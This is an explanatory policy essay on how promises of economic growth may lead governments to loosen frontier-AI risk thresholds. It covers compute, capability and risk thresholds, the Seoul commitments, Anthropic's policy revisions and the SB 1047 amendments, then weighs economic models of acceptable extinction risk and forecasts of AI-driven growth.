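# How Promises of Economic Growth Affect the AI Risks Governments Accept

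## What is an AI risk threshold, and how can a government loosen one?

Governments both regulate and promote artificial intelligence (AI). Many expect it to make their countries richer, and they justify policies with growth promises, which are public claims that AI will raise output, productivity, investment or jobs. The same governments decide how dangerous an AI system may be before the law applies. The hope of growth may make them more lenient. Checking this takes care, because a government that accepts more danger rarely says so and is more likely to change a definition or postpone a date.

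These rules mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The fear is that such a model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or that its developers could lose control of it. To limit these dangers without regulating every chatbot, a government has to set a threshold, which it can define by risk, capability or computing power.

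### Risk, capability and compute

A risk threshold is a stated level of risk (likelihood combined with severity of harm) above which an activity may not go ahead. Older industries have used them for decades. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). The British nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those levels, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until further cuts would cost far more than they are worth. An AI threshold might forbid the release of any model that raised the chance of terrorists acquiring a biological weapon by more than 0.01 percentage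 points.

A capability threshold is a specified model ability that triggers extra duties or safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set one at the point where a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Testers can give a model questions and tasks to see how close it comes, without having to estimate how many people want to carry out such attacks.

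A compute threshold is cruder still. It is based on the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The EU uses a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk, its term for large-scale harm from the most capable of these models. Compute is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an outsider can check it. But the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, points out in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

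Training compute can be a poor measure of a model's danger. The executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousand times lower than the general one. A small model trained on genomes can be more worrying than a large one that writes essays. Capability is also an incomplete measure of risk. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the University of California, Berkeley, note that a novice who learns from a model how a weapon works may still pose a tolerable risk if the novice has almost no chance of getting the materials. If suppliers became careless with those materials, the risk would rise even if the model's capability stayed the same.

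Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using each measure for a different purpose. Compute is an easy first filter for picking out models worth a closer look, but it should never be the only basis for deciding whether a model may be released. Capability should be the main trigger for safeguards. Because society cares about risk, a government or company should decide how much risk is acceptable, work out how a model could cause that much harm, and set its capability thresholds accordingly.

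Raman and colleagues found that risk thresholds are "not commonly operationalized" for AI, and their own sample thresholds use x and y in place of percentages. The reason is partly technical. AI has caused few large accidents from which to calculate a probability, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which understand their models, and governments, which have information about terrorists. A strict risk threshold also gives a company a motive to produce a low estimate.

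Even if a government could measure a risk well, it would still have to decide how much risk to accept. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits on accidents that kill 1,000 people. British authorities considered a yearly chance of one in a million acceptable for the transport of dangerous substances, while Swiss authorities considered one in a billion unacceptable for tunnels and fixed installations. The activities differ, but a thousandfold gap between two rich, cautious countries suggests that there is no natural level of acceptable risk.

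### What became of the Seoul commitments

Governments made their best-known attempt to get AI risk limits in writing in May 2024, but they let the companies write most of them. At a summit in Seoul, the UK and South Korea announced that 16 AI companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and China's Zhipu, had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. According to AGORA's archive copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each framework would state the thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. If a company could not keep a model's risk below its threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

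The commitments were voluntary, and the companies could express their thresholds in terms of risk, capability or something else. They chose the level themselves, with input from their home governments "as appropriate". In the UK government's announcement of the commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, presented managing AI risks as the way to seize the technology's "transformative potential for economic growth". In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* (2024), 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds. Raman and colleagues reported in February 2025, the month of the French summit, that such thresholds were not in common use.

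The companies have a mixed record of keeping the promise. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported that month that most of the original signatories, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not fully kept it. By December 2025, four more companies had signed and the record had improved somewhat. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 published policies, of which nine included capability thresholds and eight included conditions for halting development. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed no framework for six signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu.

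A company can loosen a limit it sets for itself. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. In February 2026 it dropped that commitment, arguing that pausing would only make it fall behind if rivals did not pause too. Williams and Freund describe a second change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. One threshold in the old policy was a model that could do all the work of a junior researcher at the company. The new threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, which is much further off. These changes loosen the limit even if, as Williams and Freund stress, Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place and the old pledge had an escape clause. Williams and Freund also prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not have kept.

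The voluntary frameworks have been turning into law. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework that defines thresholds for catastrophic risk, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks for measurable tiers based on capability. In the passages METR quotes, both require developers to have thresholds but let them choose where to set them. The UK has no defined thresholds, as its own MPs have found. Raman and colleagues argue that industry should not decide alone how much harm is tolerable, because the answer varies between countries and institutions.

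### Five ways to loosen a limit

Because the published threshold is so uninformative, it is more useful to study a government's risk tolerance, meaning the risk it allows in practice. Risk tolerance depends on the threshold itself, whom it covers, when it applies, what proof the government requires and what happens to a company that breaks the rule.

Suppose a country requires every model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to pass a test before release, showing that it cannot help a novice make a biological weapon. The law takes effect next January. An independent laboratory runs the test, and a company that releases a failed model is fined 5% of its worldwide revenue. Suppose also that developers produce 20 such models a year, two of them dangerous, and that the laboratory catches 90% of dangerous models. An average of 0.2 dangerous models a year would then reach the public.

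Everyone would notice if the government relaxed this law in the obvious way, by raising the threshold to 10^27 FLOP. So it leaves the number alone and does the following instead.

It exempts developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue, who make six of the 20 models. If their models are as likely to be dangerous as anyone else's, 0.6 dangerous models a year now go untested, and the number of dangerous models reaching the public rises to 0.74 a year.

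It postpones the law's start by two years. During that time nobody has to test anything, and four dangerous models are released, compared with 0.4 under the original law.

The government lets companies test their own models. If a company's test catches only half of the dangerous ones, the yearly total once the law takes effect is 1.3. The government could get a similar result by changing the baseline for the tests. OpenAI's policy compares the help a model gives with a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. A rule that compared each new model with its latest competitors would let the danger grow gradually, because each release would look only slightly more dangerous than the last. Raman and colleagues call this a "slippery slope".

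Finally, the government replaces the fine with a flat $1 million but keeps the line at 10^26. Some companies would now make more from releasing a failed model than they would lose. If they release half of the models that fail, the total reaches 1.65 a year, about eight times what the original law allowed.

The figures are made up, but California legislators made a similar change to a real bill in 2024. As LawAI recounts, the Senate's version of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and any model that could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. Stakeholders objected that the bill would stifle innovation. The final version kept 10^26 FLOP as the initial threshold but dropped the performance test and added a requirement that the model cost more than $100 million to train. This requirement would have made no difference at first, because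 a training run of that size already cost more than $100 million, but it would have exempted more and more models as computing became cheaper. Another amendment widened the bill's coverage to include some modified versions of covered models. The governor vetoed the bill.

### Fixed compute lines drift

Governments do sometimes raise a compute threshold, but this is weaker evidence of loosening than it appears, because a fixed threshold covers more models over time. When the Biden administration chose 10^26 FLOP in 2023, no model on the market had reached it. The first in the records of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, was xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above the line by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2030 projection ranges from 61 if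 investment stalls to 528 if it booms, but the count rises in every scenario. These counts exclude variants built on the same training run, so a law that counted variants separately would cover more models.

Epoch AI's median projection is that the compute used in the largest training run will grow 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, the largest run would be 97 times bigger after three years, and a compute threshold that started level with it would be at about a hundredth of its size. A regulator would have to raise the threshold about tenfold every 18 months to keep pace with the biggest models. If the regulator does nothing, the law becomes stricter in effect, because duties meant for a handful of companies fall on makers of fairly ordinary models.

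But developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability with less computation, for instance by distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2027 can probably do more than one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024, and some capable models will stay below the threshold. A fixed threshold can therefore become too strict for some models and too lax for others at the same time. Whether raising it means accepting more risk depends on what the newly exempt models can do.

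### The dispute over "frontier"

In 2026 this problem became an argument about how the law should define a frontier model. American legislators have mostly kept the old figure of 10^26 FLOP. California's SB 53 uses it and applies its strictest rules only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. New York's RAISE Act originally set a minimum training cost and covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language. Illinois and the draft federal Great American AI Act use the same compute threshold.

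The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published in August 2026, argues that these definitions have no strong technical basis. The think tank calls the duties they place on harmless models a "compliance tax" and admits that they can also miss dangerous models. It wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, write and update a definition based on capabilities, in consultation with the private sector. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, considers compute a workable proxy for now, but he also wants a federal definition that changes as capabilities do. He notes that the EU can already designate a model below its compute threshold, while the California and New York laws don't explicitly provide for this. LawAI, commenting on a draft report for California,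 also preferred compute for now, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the size of the developer. It warned that without regular updates a law may soon stop covering the systems it was written for.

Nearly everyone in this argument wants the definition of "frontier" to change over time, but they are less clear about what it should track. The Center for Data Innovation wants the category to be based on dangerous capabilities and to contain relatively few models, and these aims will conflict if dangerous capabilities become common. If "frontier" means any model above a fixed level of danger, the category will grow, and so will the cost of compliance. If it means the best few models of the day, older models become exempt as better ones are released, and the government tolerates more risk every year without anyone voting for it. A model that can help a novice make a weapon is no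 safer because a better one has been released, so exempting older models is harmless only if they were never dangerous or if defences have caught up with them.

LawAI observes that an agency can revise a definition much faster than Congress can amend a statute, although American courts have recently become less willing to defer to agencies' readings of the law. Speed is useful when the technology changes every few months, but it also means that an agency under pressure to deliver growth could narrow the definition with far less public argument than a new statute would bring.

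## Does a larger expected benefit justify accepting more risk?

An official who narrows a definition to promote growth may be making a reasonable trade. People routinely accept danger in exchange for things they want, and a country that refused every risk would have no electricity or roads. Engineers, psychologists, safety regulators and economists have all tried to determine how much extra danger a given benefit can justify, and whether some dangers are too great for any benefit. Their answers can differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

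### Reading acceptable risk off the past

Chauncey Starr, the dean of engineering at UCLA, made the best-known early attempt to measure how much risk people accept for a given benefit in "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk", which *Science* published in 1969. He wanted to judge new technologies by how society had treated old ones. He assumed that people had reached a roughly optimal balance between risk and benefit by trial and error, so the death rates they tolerated would show what they found acceptable. For each activity, Starr compared the deaths per hour of exposure with the benefit in dollars, which he estimated from what people spent on the activity or what it added to their incomes.

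Starr concluded that the risk people accepted rose with roughly the cube of the benefit. He also found that they accepted risks about a thousand times greater from activities they had chosen, such as skiing, than from ones they had not, such as the public supply of electricity. Applied to AI, the cube rule would be very permissive, since a tenfold increase in the expected benefit would allow a thousandfold increase in the risk. But someone killed by a pathogen that a terrorist designed with an AI model has not chosen the risk, so Starr's much stricter standard for involuntary risks would apply.

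The method's weakness is that it treats whatever happened as what people wanted. If a government tolerated a dangerous factory because its owner was well connected, or because nobody knew about the danger, the deaths it caused would still count as evidence of what society accepts.

In *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and to say how much risk would be acceptable. The participants saw little systematic relationship between the existing risks and the benefits. They generally thought the existing risks were too high, whereas Starr had supposed that the existing balance of risk and benefit was optimal.

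The participants did agree with him that benefits matter. The risk levels they would accept, unlike the existing levels, tended to be higher for more beneficial activities. The study therefore casts more doubt on using history as a guide to acceptable risk than on accepting more risk for a larger benefit. It was also small, and members of one civic group are not a representative sample of the public.

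### A ceiling that benefits cannot lift

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace and industrial safety, accepts more risk in return for benefits only up to a limit. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three bands. For members of the public, the boundaries are the same as the nuclear regulator's, and the top band begins at a yearly risk of death of one in 10,000. For workers, it begins at one in 1,000. In the middle band, people tolerate a risk in return for jobs, cheaper goods or electricity, as long as the operator keeps it as low as reasonably practicable. In the top band, HSE regards the risk as unacceptable "whatever the level of benefits". HSE also says the yearly chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site should not be above one in 5,000.

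HSE added a ceiling because ordinary cost-benefit analysis doesn't have one. Suppose a chemical plant exposes each of its 1,000 neighbours to a yearly risk of death of one in 5,000. On average, it will kill one of them every five years. In 2001 HSE valued the prevention of a death at about £1 million, so the expected harm is £200,000 a year. A plant that earned £100 million a year would easily pass a cost-benefit test but fail HSE's test, because each neighbour faces twice the permitted risk, and HSE starts from the idea that every individual has a right to a certain level of protection. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites with major accident hazards, requires operators in the top band to reduce the risk "almost irrespective of cost".

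The ceiling restricts risk less than it seems to. HSE calls its figures guidelines, allows exceptions for "exceptional reasons" and notes that what is tolerable may differ between peace and war. It also admits that the limits on individual risk "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, about one in 21,000 British construction workers died at work, far below the yearly limit of one in 1,000, which HSE had derived for the hardest activities to control.

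HSE derived its limit on disasters from Canvey Island, a cluster of industrial installations on the Thames. Ministers had judged the risk there just tolerable after some improvements, and their decision about an existing industry became the standard for others. An operator can't use economic benefits to justify exceeding the limit, but those benefits may well have influenced how high the limit is. The same could happen with a risk threshold for AI.

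HSE has kept the system for a quarter of a century. It was updating its guidance in June 2025 but said it had no intention of changing the principles.

### Pricing a gamble on extinction

Economists tend to ask how much benefit would justify a risk instead of setting a maximum acceptable risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this approach to human extinction, asking what chance of it would be worth taking for much faster growth.

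Jones's answer depends heavily on two numbers. The first, v, is the value of a year of life relative to a year's consumption. American estimates put a year of life at around $250,000 and consumption per person at around $40,000 a year, a ratio of 6.25, which Jones rounds to 6. The second, γ (gamma), measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so wellbeing has an upper limit.

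A simplified, one-off version of the problem shows how the two numbers work together. It is not Jones's own model. Suppose humanity can take a single gamble. With probability p, everyone dies. Otherwise, everyone's consumption rises immediately and permanently to g times its present level. If humanity declines, consumption stays where it is. Let death be worth 0 and life at today's living standards v, and let G be the extra wellbeing from being richer, in the same units. The gamble is worth taking if (1 − p)(v + G) is greater than v, so the break-even probability of extinction is

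p = G / (v + G)

where G is ln g if γ is 1, and (1 − g^(1−γ)) / (γ − 1) otherwise. With v at 6, the results are as follows.

| Rise in consumption | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Doubling | 10.4% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| Tenfold | 27.7% | 13.0% | 7.6% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 14.3% | 7.7% |

For a small gain, γ hardly matters, and the acceptable risk is about a sixth of the percentage gain. For large gains, γ matters a lot. If γ is 1, unlimited wealth would justify any risk short of certain death. If γ is 2, no amount of money can justify a risk above 14.3%, or 13.8% with the unrounded value of v. In that case, a minister who promises a tenfold rise in living standards instead of a doubling can justify less than twice as much risk.

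In Jones's first model, humanity chooses how long to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10%, compared with the roughly 2% Americans are used to, and carries a 1% chance of extinction. As people get richer, their lives become more valuable relative to further growth, and they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. If γ is 1, this takes 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and humanity has accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have accepted a 4% risk of extinction.

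The result is just as sensitive to the risk. If the yearly chance of extinction is 2% instead of 1%, humanity shouldn't switch the AI on at all, even if γ is 1. Jones says both figures are "completely made up", and expert estimates vary enough to include either. A policy that changes from 40 years of use to none because of a difference nobody can measure would be hard to defend. A 50–50 mix of the two figures in his formula, with γ at 1, gives about seven and a half years of use and roughly a one-in-ten chance of extinction.

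HSE would forbid every one of these gambles. A 1% yearly chance that everyone dies gives each person a 1% yearly chance of death, which is a hundred times HSE's limit for members of the public. Raising γ from 1 to 3 shortens how long Jones would run the AI, but it doesn't change the yearly risk while the AI is running.

### What counts as a benefit

The simplified gamble assumes that there would be no growth without AI. Jones's second model instead assumes that consumption would still grow at 2% a year. If γ is 2, the largest risk worth taking for unlimited wealth then falls from 14.3% to 7.1%, because people would eventually have become much richer without the gamble. For 10% annual growth rather than unlimited wealth, the limit is 4.9%. A promise of growth can therefore justify only as much risk as AI's *additional* contribution is worth, and only if safer uses of AI couldn't provide the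 same growth.

Longer lives justify accepting far more risk than extra money does. Jones considers an AI that also halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With 10% growth, the acceptable risk of extinction rises from 4.9% to 29% if γ is 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% if γ is 3. Extra years of life are in the same units as the years extinction would take away, and they don't lose their value as people get richer.

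This is probably the best argument for accepting a large risk. But it is about medicine, so a government can't use it to support a promise about output or investment. A government making this argument would have to show that AI would extend lives this much and that people couldn't get most of the same cures from less dangerous systems, or from the same systems a few years later.

### Who gains and who could die

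Jones's models give everyone the same consumption, but he points out that willingness to take the gamble should vary with income. Poor people gain more from extra consumption, so they should be willing to accept a higher risk of death for it. If γ is 2, his formula implies that an American with average consumption should accept a 7.7% chance of death to double that consumption, someone with half the average should accept 16.7%, and someone with twice the average should accept 3.7%.

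But the people who gain from AI may not be poor, or even live in the same country as the poor. Suppose AI doubled consumption for one person in 25, roughly the American share of the world's population, and did nothing for anyone else. If every life counts equally and everyone starts with the same consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.7% to 0.3%. For the other 24 people, no risk is worth taking. The government of the country that gains will miss this if it counts only its own citizens, because the gains are widely shared among them.

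Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sets a lower limit on risk for the public than for workers, because workers at least get a wage from a dangerous plant, while its neighbours have the risk imposed on them. An extinction risk from one country's AI would fall on everyone, but no equivalent body can set a limit for the whole world.

Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse than that. If they are right, every level of risk he calculates as acceptable is too high.

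### When faster growth is a reason to wait

Jones leaves out the option of waiting until the technology is safer, although he says it might be the best one. Tom Houlden added a pause to the model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, and in corrected code from August 2025, some delay is optimal in certain cases. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, show that a technology that promises faster growth should sometimes spread more slowly.

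In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage, and some can't switch back. They give the example of schools that adopt language models, discover that the models harm learning, and can't get rid of them. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but every year without one makes a future disaster seem less likely. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen and an average wait of 20 years if it does. On those figures, the chance of a disaster still to come falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40. The least dangerous sectors should therefore adopt first, and the rest should follow as confidence grows.

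Faster growth strengthens the case for caution because waiting a year forgoes only that year's extra output, while getting stuck with a harmful technology causes yearly damage that grows as the technology improves. At the 4% discount rate Acemoglu and Lensman use, a net loss that starts at $1 a year costs $71 in today's money if it grows by 2.6% a year and $500 if it grows by 3.8%. They calculate that full adoption should take about 40 years at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher one.

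The result holds only if the damage in each affected sector exceeds everything the technology produces there, grows with the technology's capabilities, and is at least partly irreversible. In the 40- and 60-year examples, the damage is between one and five times that output. If the damage is smaller than the output, faster growth calls for faster adoption, as one would expect. Even when the damage is larger, faster growth can favour quicker adoption in the early years, because the new technology overtakes the old one sooner.

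Two other assumptions favour delay. The first is that people learn about the danger simply by waiting, whereas in practice they may have to use a technology to discover what is wrong with it. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that this could justify early experiments in a few sectors, and that faster adoption may be best if regulation can prevent misuse. The second is a growth rate of 3.8%, only just below the discount rate of 4%. As the two rates converge, the cost of permanent damage approaches infinity and optimal adoption falls to zero, so the 60-year figure is quite sensitive to the rates chosen.

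In the model, companies left to decide for themselves will adopt too early if they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order, since a use can be profitable for a company and terrible for everyone else. A government could tax each use according to its expected harm, or ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until more time has passed without a disaster. The economist Joshua Gans finds instead that making companies liable for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them beforehand. That seems plausible for accidents a company can afford to pay for, but liability can't work for extinction because no one would survive to bring a claim.

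### Growing out of danger

Besides being the reward for accepting risk, growth might reduce the risk by getting humanity through a dangerous period sooner. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) consider a world where the danger depends on which technologies exist. For example, if people can engineer deadly viruses but can't yet detect them quickly, each year until they can is dangerous.

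Suppose good defences take 50 years to develop, and each year until then carries a 0.1% chance of extinction. The total risk is about 5%. If every kind of technology advances twice as fast, the period lasts 25 years and the total risk is about 2.5%. If technology stops advancing halfway, the yearly risk continues indefinitely and the total risk approaches 100%.

Wealth also helps, because as people get richer they value another car or holiday less and staying alive more, so they become willing to give up more consumption for safety. Provided γ is greater than 1, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a government making the best possible decisions would let the yearly risk rise at first and then cut it towards zero. They call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the idea that some problems get worse and then better as a country develops. In their simulation, humanity has about a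 65% chance of surviving in the long run, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology today would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. In a December 2025 revision of the paper, they concluded that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and may be high.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, growth makes people safer largely because governments respond to it by tightening their rules. A government that uses the prospect of growth as a reason to relax its rules would lose much of this safety benefit, so the model does not support loose limits. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that their findings are not an argument against regulating risky technologies.

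The acceleration also has to be broad. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, dangerous technology speeds up while safety measures improve at the old pace, and the chance of long-term survival drops to zero. A policy that spends heavily on AI models and neglects defences against their misuse looks more like this example than like the balanced growth of their main model. If the danger comes from developing a new technology rather than from its continued existence, they find that going faster can raise the total risk, lower it or make no difference. Jones's first model is of this kind. If humanity is going to run the AI for 40 years' worth of progress anyway, fitting that progress into 20 years doesn't change the total chance of extinction.

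Critics have also questioned whether wealth makes countries careful. The philosopher David Thorstad objected that a 2020 draft treated consumption as the source of the danger, when technology is a more likely one, an objection explained in the forum post *Summary: High risk, low reward*. The later version makes technology the source, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers him. Carl Shulman's criticism is harder to answer. In the comments on another early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, he argued that countries may spend money on dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, and that they can have this fear however rich they are. If he is right, a rich government in an arms race might never put safety first.

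### Paying to reduce the risk, and counting the unborn

A government can also spend some of its wealth on reducing the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value American policymakers place on a life, roughly $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. If the risk is spread over 20 years, spending 5% of GDP a year could be worthwhile, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk. In most of the cases he models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

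A government that expects AI to make its citizens much richer should also expect them to value their lives more highly and to have more money to spend on protecting them. The promise of growth is therefore a reason to spend more on safety, whether or not it also strengthens the case for going ahead with AI.

None of these spending figures include any value for people who haven't been born. Including them usually strengthens the case for caution. In Jones's 2023 model, if γ is 2 and AI brings unlimited wealth but doesn't lengthen lives, putting more weight on the future cuts the acceptable risk of extinction from 7.1% to 3.1%. As that weight increases further, the acceptable risk approaches zero, because an endless future is at stake and even unlimited wealth adds only a limited amount to its value.

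But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change pushes the acceptable risk above 90%. Future people would live longer too, and in this version their number would keep growing. Jones checks the result in a simpler setting with a fixed number of births and no discounting. There, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50%, which is lower but still an even chance of human extinction. This argument is a poor basis for a legal limit because the acceptable risk can be almost zero or 90%, depending on what one assumes about medicine.

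In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley give a different reason for leaving future generations out of cost-benefit analysis. Taking those generations' interests seriously could require extreme sacrifices from people alive today, and democratic governments can't base catastrophe policy on that. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies, without counting future generations, that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. Governments already routinely use the values of life this analysis requires. HSE, for example, took its £1 million value of life from the department that appraised new road schemes.

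## How solid are the growth promises, and what do strict limits cost?

A government that wants to trade safety for growth needs to know how much growth AI will bring and how much of it a strict limit would take away. Ministers often quote a figure for the growth AI will bring, but economists' estimates range from less than 0.1% to 45% a year. Hardly anyone has tried to estimate how much growth would be lost by limiting the most capable models.

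### Why the forecasts differ so much

Daron Acemoglu, the MIT economist whose work with Lensman favours slow adoption of risky technologies, made one of the lowest forecasts. Writing in Fortune (2024), he estimated that AI could meaningfully affect only 4.6% of tasks in the American economy within ten years, and that businesses gain about 14% in productivity where they use it. Multiplying the two gives a little over 0.6%. Acemoglu forecast that total factor productivity, the output a country gets from the same labour and capital, would rise by 0.66% over the decade, or about 0.06% a year.

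Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, get a much larger estimate from a similar calculation. In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) multiply the gain per task by the share of tasks AI can speed up and the share of firms that will use it in their core business. For the gain per task, they use 30%, the average of the three most precise experimental estimates. They think AI can speed up 50–80% of tasks in finance, software and professional services, against 10–30% in farming, mining and construction. They expect between 30% and about 60% of British and American firms to have adopted it by 2034. On these assumptions, AI adds 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual growth in labour productivity (output per hour worked) in both countries.

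The forecasts differ mostly in how much of the economy they expect AI to reach, as a rough example shows. Suppose AI can speed up 40% of a country's tasks and 45% of its firms adopt it. AI then affects 18% of all tasks, about four times the share in Acemoglu's forecast. If the gain on each task is also about twice his, total factor productivity rises by 5.4% over the decade, roughly eight times as much as he forecasts.

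The gap between 0.4 and 1.3 comes partly from different assumptions about how fast AI is adopted. In the slow case, AI spreads at the speed electricity did. In the fast case, it spreads at the speed mobile phones did, and firms also have extra software that makes the models more useful. At the top of the range, AI would raise productivity about as much as computers and the internet did in the United States during the 1990s boom, which is optimistic but has a precedent.

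These forecasts may be too low, because AI models have become much better since the economists chose their inputs. Filippucci and colleagues used what language models could do in 2023 to judge which tasks AI could speed up. They also left out the possibility that AI could replace people at every task.

Robin Hanson considered that possibility in 2001 and calculated economic growth of 45% a year. At present, a company that keeps buying machines eventually runs out of people to work with them. If machines could do all the work, including making more machines, the workforce would grow as fast as factories could build it. Automated research could speed this up, with each generation of AI designing a better one. But this argument depends on machines doing all the work. If a tenth of the work still needed people and took them as long as before, output per person could rise tenfold at most, however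 fast the machines were.

The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the 2026 Economic Report of the President, lists Hanson's figure alongside more ordinary forecasts. Most of these estimate how much AI will have raised GDP after about ten years. They include 0.9–1.6% from Acemoglu, 7% from Goldman Sachs, and 20–45% from Aldasoro and colleagues, who assume that AI affects every sector. Aldasoro's upper estimate of 45% over ten years amounts to an extra 3.8% of growth a year, whereas Hanson's 45% *a year* would make the economy 41 times larger in that time. The chapter mostly excludes AI that can do everything humans can.

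### Building data centres is not the same as using them

The White House also calculates that AI investment raised American GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025, "seemingly ruling out the lowest few estimates" of growth from AI. This is a mistake, because Acemoglu was forecasting how much more people would produce by using AI, and building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses it. The White House concedes in a footnote to the chapter that the 1.3% comes before any productivity gains.

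Even the spending has added less to GDP than its size suggests, because American companies import most of the equipment. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the actual economy with one that had no data-centre boom. He estimates that by the third quarter of 2026 the boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying rise in share prices, though he notes that this is the result of one model. Spending on data centres and their equipment has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. By that quarter it was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but imports made up about one percentage point of that. Private investment in everything else fell from 16.8% to 16.1% of GDP.

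National accounts support the point about imports. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) shows that extra imports of computers and chips roughly offset the extra investment in computers and software in figures for the third quarter of 2026. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, found a similar pattern in 2025, though they think services sold from the new data centres could soon add to GDP on a scale comparable to the investment.

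AI's effect on productivity is less clear. American output per hour rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the first estimate in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is a respectable rate, but AI may have contributed little to it. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI's effect on total productivity was still small and that the recent improvement mostly began before generative AI spread. They still think large and lasting effects are likely. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Alex Imas changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the official data, which he believes show signs of gains from AI.

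If AI were responsible for faster productivity growth, productivity should be accelerating in finance and software but not in construction. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) found that productivity did grow faster in the industries most exposed to AI, but the trends in all groups had been fairly consistent over time.

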